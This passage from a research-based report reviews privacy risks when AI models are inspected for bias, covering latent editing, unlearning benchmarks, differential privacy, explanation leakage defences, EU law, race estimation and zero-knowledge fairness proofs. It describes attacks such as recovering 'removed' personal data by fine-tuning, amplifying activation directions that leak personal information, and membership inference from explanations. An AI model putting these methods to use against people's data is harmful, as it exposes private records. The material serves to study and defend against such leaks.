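4. Set the top latents to zero each time the model produces a token, then convert the result back into ordinary activations.

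A variant called steering replaces the last step. It trains a probe on the top latents to find a direction associated with email addresses, then pushes the active latents in the opposite direction. The table shows the share of prompts that revealed the correct address and the average accuracy on three question-answering tests.

| Edit | Addresses revealed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.5% |
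| 100 latents set to zero | 3.72% | 58.5% |
| 1,000 latents set to zero | 0.03% | 58.3% |
| 2,000 latents set to zero | 0.01% | 58.1% |
| Strongest steering of top latents | 0.00% | 58.2% |

The side effects look small, but the accuracy tests covered only general knowledge, science and physical reasoning. They would not show whether the model could still give a hospital's public email address or repeat an address the user had just supplied. The edit may well block these uses too, since the researchers chose latents that respond to email addresses in general.

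The edit also leaves the memorised addresses in the weights. A company could use the edit to protect a service it runs itself, but anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without it. Frikha and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could recover the addresses in other ways.

Unlearning methods change a model's weights so that it stops producing particular information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 of them in *PrivUn*, mainly on Enron data. They asked the model directly for the information it was meant to forget, then gave it a few examples in the prompt, and finally fine-tuned it to see whether the information returned. Most methods changed mainly the last layers and left traces of the data in earlier ones, so fine-tuning could bring it back. The team's own method, which intervened in several layers, still let fine-tuning recover about 30 percent of the information.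 An attacker may not need access to the weights, because some companies let customers fine-tune their models over the internet.

Unlearning one person's details can also affect what a model retains about others. Chen and colleagues found that this effect depended on whether two people's details pushed the weights in similar directions during training, and had almost nothing to do with who had emailed whom. The effect would be hard for anyone outside the company to predict.

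Removal may be incomplete partly because unlearning methods change the wrong weights. To test this in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted details of invented people in known weights. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then used three existing methods to try to remove the details of half the groups.

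The researchers measured how well each method targeted the right weights with an AUC, where 0.5 means no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller of their two models, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while a comparison method that was given the location of the details scored 0.915. SimNPO still made the model much less likely to reproduce the addresses, which shows that a model can stop revealing data that it still contains.

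Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked for the removed addresses up to 200 times. Many addresses resurfaced with two of the existing methods, fewer with SimNPO, and the fewest with the method that used the known storage location. But for phone and driving licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as that method did. Developers of real models do not know where training has stored each detail, and it may not be in one place. The researchers therefore suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, which would make it easier to remove later.

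Locating memorised data can also help attackers. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes directions in a model's activations that, when amplified, make the model reveal more personal information. If a developer publishes such a direction so that others can suppress it, attackers also learn which direction to amplify.

### What each kind of access exposes

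A company that wants outsiders to check its model for bias could publish the weights, give an auditor access to the model and its activations, or release only the findings of its own inspection.

| Release | Memorised training data | Users' prompts and traits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, to everyone | Anyone can try to extract it, including details that the company tried to remove | Safe unless activations leak, but then much easier to recover |
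| Model and activations, to an auditor | The auditor can try to extract it | The auditor can recover prompts and infer traits |
| Findings only | Safe unless the findings quote it | Safe unless the findings quote prompts or describe individuals |

Publishing weights is the hardest choice to reverse, because the company cannot recall copies if someone later asks it to delete their details. An auditor given activations can see more about current users, but the company knows who the auditor is and can choose which activations to share. For example, it could supply activations from invented loan applications, which would still let the auditor test whether race affects the decision.

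Releasing only findings exposes the least, but outsiders have to trust the company's account. Findings can also contain personal data. To work out what a latent represented, Ahsan and Wallace read the passages in hospital notes that activated it most strongly. A hospital that published those passages as evidence would be publishing parts of its patients' records.

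## Allowing inspection while protecting privacy

Lenders and hospitals can limit these leaks by adding random noise to a model or its explanations, by showing sensitive material only to inspectors bound to confidentiality, or by using cryptography to prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. Each approach also limits what an inspector can learn about bias.

### Differential privacy

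Differential privacy limits how much the presence of one person's record can affect what an organisation releases. Let *M* be a procedure that involves chance, such as training a model or computing an explanation, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in only one person's record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

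A smaller *ε* means stronger protection, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is zero, including a patient's record can make any result at most 11 percent more likely. The inequality also limits membership inference, whatever method the attacker uses. An attacker who wrongly flags 0.1 percent of outsiders can correctly identify at most 0.11 percent of members when *ε* is 0.1, and 0.74 percent when *ε* is 2. When *ε* is 8, the formula gives 298 percent, so it sets no limit.

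Developers often add the noise during training. A model learns in many small steps, each adjusting the weights to fit a few records better. In private training, the software caps each record's contribution to the adjustment and adds random noise to the total. Any explanation computed from the finished model alone then has the same guarantee, however many people request one. The guarantee does not cover explanations that also use the training records, such as displays of similar past patients, and it does not hide the inputs of the person whose decision is being explained.

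The alternative is to leave the model as it is and add noise to each explanation. Each release then weakens the privacy protection. Under basic composition, the simplest accounting rule, the values of *ε* add up, so 20 releases at *ε* = 0.1 each have a total *ε* of 2. One person's record could then make a particular series of explanations up to 7.4 times as likely. More refined rules can give a smaller total, but it still grows with each release. A lender that explains thousands of refusals would have to make each explanation noisier or eventually stop giving them.

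Huang and colleagues found that private training made their attacks on the same image classifiers much less successful while accuracy stayed high. *DeepLeak*, however, reports that private training with *ε* between 8 and 10 reduced the performance of three image classifiers by 10, 8 and 2.5 percent. On two of the three datasets, it also made Integrated Gradients explanations less stable, increasing their response to tiny changes in the image by 10 and 24 percent. With *ε* that high, the inequality offers little protection, so the case for these settings depends mainly on how well they resist known attacks.

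### Noise, clipping and masking

*DeepLeak* looks for defences that need less computation and don't require retraining the model. It tests 15 explanation methods on two collections of everyday photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one of traffic signs. The attacker trains a substitute model, collects that model's explanations for images inside and outside its training data, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The paper measures leakage as the share of training images the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of other images.

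Some explanation methods have adjustable settings, and for these the researchers searched for settings that leaked less. For example, SHAP leaks less if it scores a few large regions of an image instead of many small ones. For methods without such settings, they altered the attributions in three steps:

1. Clipping limits extreme values, which might otherwise make a training image stand out.
2. Masking sets the weakest values to zero.
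3. Random noise blurs what remains.

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with private training for comparison.

| Explanation method | Default settings | *DeepLeak* defences | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| ProtoDash (displays typical examples) | 14.9% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| Anchors (gives if-then rules) | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% |

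The researchers report that default settings leak up to 74.9 percent more than earlier work found, and that their defences cut leakage by 46.5 to 95 percent while reducing usefulness by an average of at most 3.3 percent. All of these figures need qualifying. On CIFAR-100, an earlier attack identified more training images than the researchers' own attack did for five of the seven methods they compared.

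Their attack may also partly detect an image's source rather than its membership in the training set. It worked poorly until they trained it with outside images from a different source than the training images, and the test images may have differed in the same way. Private training raised the measured leakage for Anchors on CIFAR-100 from 43 to 62 percent, which adds to this suspicion.

The loss of usefulness is the least reliable figure. The 3.3 percent appears to average only the eight of 45 cases in which explanations became less useful, and the worst loss was 8.4 percent. More importantly, the researchers measured usefulness only by stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. A blank explanation would be perfectly stable. Adding only noise to one type of attribution map for traffic signs improved its stability by 88 percent, although noise cannot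 have made the map describe the model better. An auditor looking for a proxy needs accurate attributions, and this measure does not test accuracy.

The defences also lack a formal guarantee, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose the amount of noise by searching for settings that defeated their own attack. Differential privacy would require them to calculate how much one training record could change the explanation and add enough noise to hide that change. A new attack might therefore succeed where theirs failed, as happened with LIME.

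### The cost to small groups

Noise that hides one person's record among thousands can also obscure the results for a group of 20. Suppose the invented lender publishes the average postcode attribution for each racial group, with individual attributions limited to between −1 and 1. Changing one person's record can move the average for a group of *n* people by at most 2/*n*. A standard method, the Laplace mechanism, achieves differential privacy by adding noise with an average size of 2/(*nε*). The table shows the average noise size for *ε* = 0.1.

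| People in the group | Average size of the noise |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 1.0 |

The real averages in the earlier example were +0.9 and −0.9. An auditor could easily see that gap if each group had 1,000 members, but for a group of 20 the noise would typically be larger than the attribution. The lender could choose a larger *ε* for small groups, but that would give their members less privacy.

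Private training has a similar effect on accuracy. Records from a small group often fit the general pattern poorly, so the model needs larger adjustments to learn from them, but private training caps large adjustments. In 2019, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that private training reduced accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. Their model for classifying gender from photographs was less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap. Unusual records also tend to be the easiest to expose, so private training can reduce accuracy most for the people who most need its protection.

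### Recording race to test for racial bias

Privacy law discourages organisations from collecting the protected attributes they need to compare groups. European law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, health and religion, though not sex. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems (broadly, the companies that develop them) to find and correct bias.

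The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the digital omnibus, replaced this exception with a broader one, Article 4a. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems. A bank that buys a credit model can now rely on the exception to test the model with data on applicants' ethnicity. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

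The exception applies only when using the data is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation must restrict reuse, protect the data with measures such as replacing names with codes, and give access only to authorised people who have a duty of confidentiality. No other party may receive or access the data. The organisation must also record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

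In a joint opinion that the National Law Review dates to 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended allowing such use only where strictly necessary and, as Mondaq reports, where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious". The final text keeps the strict necessity test. For the newly covered organisations, it also requires that the bias be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. These organisations may test for bias but are not required to.

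Some of the conditions could hinder good audits. A lender might struggle to justify using real ethnicity data if it could answer the same question with pairs of invented applications, although such pairs cannot show how many real applicants from each group it refuses. Deleting the data after a correction makes it harder to check the model again when the mix of borrowers changes. The ban on access by other parties could also exclude an independent auditor. The lender might run the auditor's software itself and hand over only the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust that the lender had used the right data.

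### Estimating the missing attribute

Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally cannot ask applicants their race, so they often have to estimate it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, does this from an applicant's surname and address, using census figures. Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the rest to group A, so the odds of group B are 1.5 to 1. If members of group B are a third as likely as members of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds fall to 0.5 to 1, a probability of 33 percent. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

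Mistakes in these estimates can hide a disparity. The lender in the first example approved 68 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, a disparate-impact ratio of 0.74. Suppose that 80 percent of the people an auditor assigns to group A really belong to it, as do 70 percent of those assigned to group B, and that the mistakes have nothing to do with the lender's decisions. The approval rates would then appear to be

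0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 50 = 64.4 percent for group A, and

0.3 × 68 + 0.7 × 50 = 55.4 percent for group B.

The apparent gap is half the real one. The ratio rises to 0.86, so a lender that fails the four-fifths rule would seem to pass it.

If the mistakes are related to the decisions, the auditor can overestimate the gap instead. Suppose the lender mainly refuses members of group B who live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to that group. The method will tend to identify these applicants correctly and to assign members of group B who live elsewhere to group A. The auditor would then be comparing the worst-treated part of group B with everyone else. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for random mistakes, but correcting for mistakes related to the decisions requires a sample of applicants whose race is known.

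### Giving an auditor more than the applicant

A lender can give different people different information. It could send each applicant the reasons for its decision and let an auditor, bound by contract or law to keep the details confidential, examine the model, its training data and its decisions. The auditor would publish only the findings, adding noise to group averages if necessary. Similarly, under the EU's trade-secret ruling, a data protection authority or court sees information that may be withheld from the applicant.

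This arrangement allows an auditor to follow up on unexpected results and compare many people's records, as researchers did with the hospital algorithm. But the auditor could also copy personal data, so the lender should share only what the audit needs. The public also has to trust an auditor the lender may be paying.

A dishonest lender might cheat by finding out which applications an auditor will test and changing the model's answers for those alone. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes that the auditor select test cases from a larger pool and obtain the model's answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides the selection from the lender. To cheat, the lender would then have to alter answers across much of the pool, and the auditor can make extra checks from outside to catch this. But the lender could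 treat the pool fairly and everyone else unfairly, so if the pool does not represent real applicants, passing the audit may be little evidence that the lender treats them fairly.

### Proving fairness without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A lender would first publish a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of model weights without disclosing them. It would then prove that the committed model passes a fairness test. In principle, applicants could later check that the same model had decided their applications.

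The direct approach is to run the model on a test dataset inside the proof and compare the groups' approval rates. This is slow for large models, because the proof has to cover every calculation. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, avoid running the model at all. They calculate an upper limit on the gap from its weights and some summary statistics about the two groups, which could come from a census. For logistic regression, the limit is

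gap ≤ ¼ |Σ *w*ⱼ*d*ⱼ| + ½ Σ |*w*ⱼ|*r*ⱼ.

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight on input *j*, *d*ⱼ is the difference between the two groups' averages for that input, and *r*ⱼ is the furthest anyone is from their own group's average. The ¼ is the steepest slope of the curve that converts scores into probabilities.

Suppose postcode is the only input and has a weight of 3. The groups average 0.8 and 0.2, and nobody is more than 0.2 from their group's average. The limit on the gap is then ¼ × 1.8 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75. The real gap is only about 0.4 if an applicant with an index of 0.5 has an even chance of approval. Each added input increases the second sum, so the limit is much looser for realistic models, as Zhang and colleagues' results show.

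| Dataset | Model | Real gap | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Logistic regression | 0.192 | 10.32 |
| Census income | Neural network | 0.138 | 98.37 |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 0.102 | 11.74 |
| German credit | Neural network | 0.087 | 2,021.59 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.232 | 8.08 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.249 | 172.99 |

The gap between two approval rates can never exceed 1, so none of these limits excludes any possible gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating the limit as a score and comparing it with the scores of public models of the same design. Among models of the same design on the same dataset, fairer ones scored lower, but the differences could be small. Reducing the real gap in the census income networks from 0.095 to 0.007 lowered the score only from 57 to 55.

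The proofs are quick to produce on a laptop, taking 3 to 6 milliseconds for logistic regression and 343 seconds for a neural network with 47 million parameters. But the direct approach took only 5.4 seconds for logistic regression on the census income data, and it establishes the actual gap on that dataset. A lender with a simple model therefore has little reason to prove a loose limit instead.

For neural networks, the direct approach can require a lot of computation. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reduces this by checking only a sample of the answers a model has given to real customers, which also makes it harder for a company to certify one model and use another. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this method would take about four days (343,000 seconds) for a network with 62,000 parameters. Franzese and colleagues report that it can handle networks with tens of millions.

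A valid proof can still mislead if the lender controls what goes into it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) warns that a company that chooses the test data can forge data to make its model look fair. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a proposed system for proving fair-lending figures to bank supervisors, notes that a pass mark set too loosely produces "cryptographically-verified false assurance". The system also clips extreme input values to make the proof work, which could affect some groups more than others. The researchers have not yet tested whether it does.

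Such proofs also still need data on protected attributes. Someone has to know or estimate which group each person in the test data belongs to, or supply averages for each group. Census averages describe everyone in an area, who may differ considerably from the people who apply for loans.

A proof also cannot establish that a model predicts the right thing. The company behind the hospital algorithm could have proved that the algorithm forecast costs about equally well for Black and white patients, and the proof would not have revealed the label bias. Checking the choice of label does not require cryptography, because a company can disclose the label and the model's purpose without revealing the model's weights or any patient's record.
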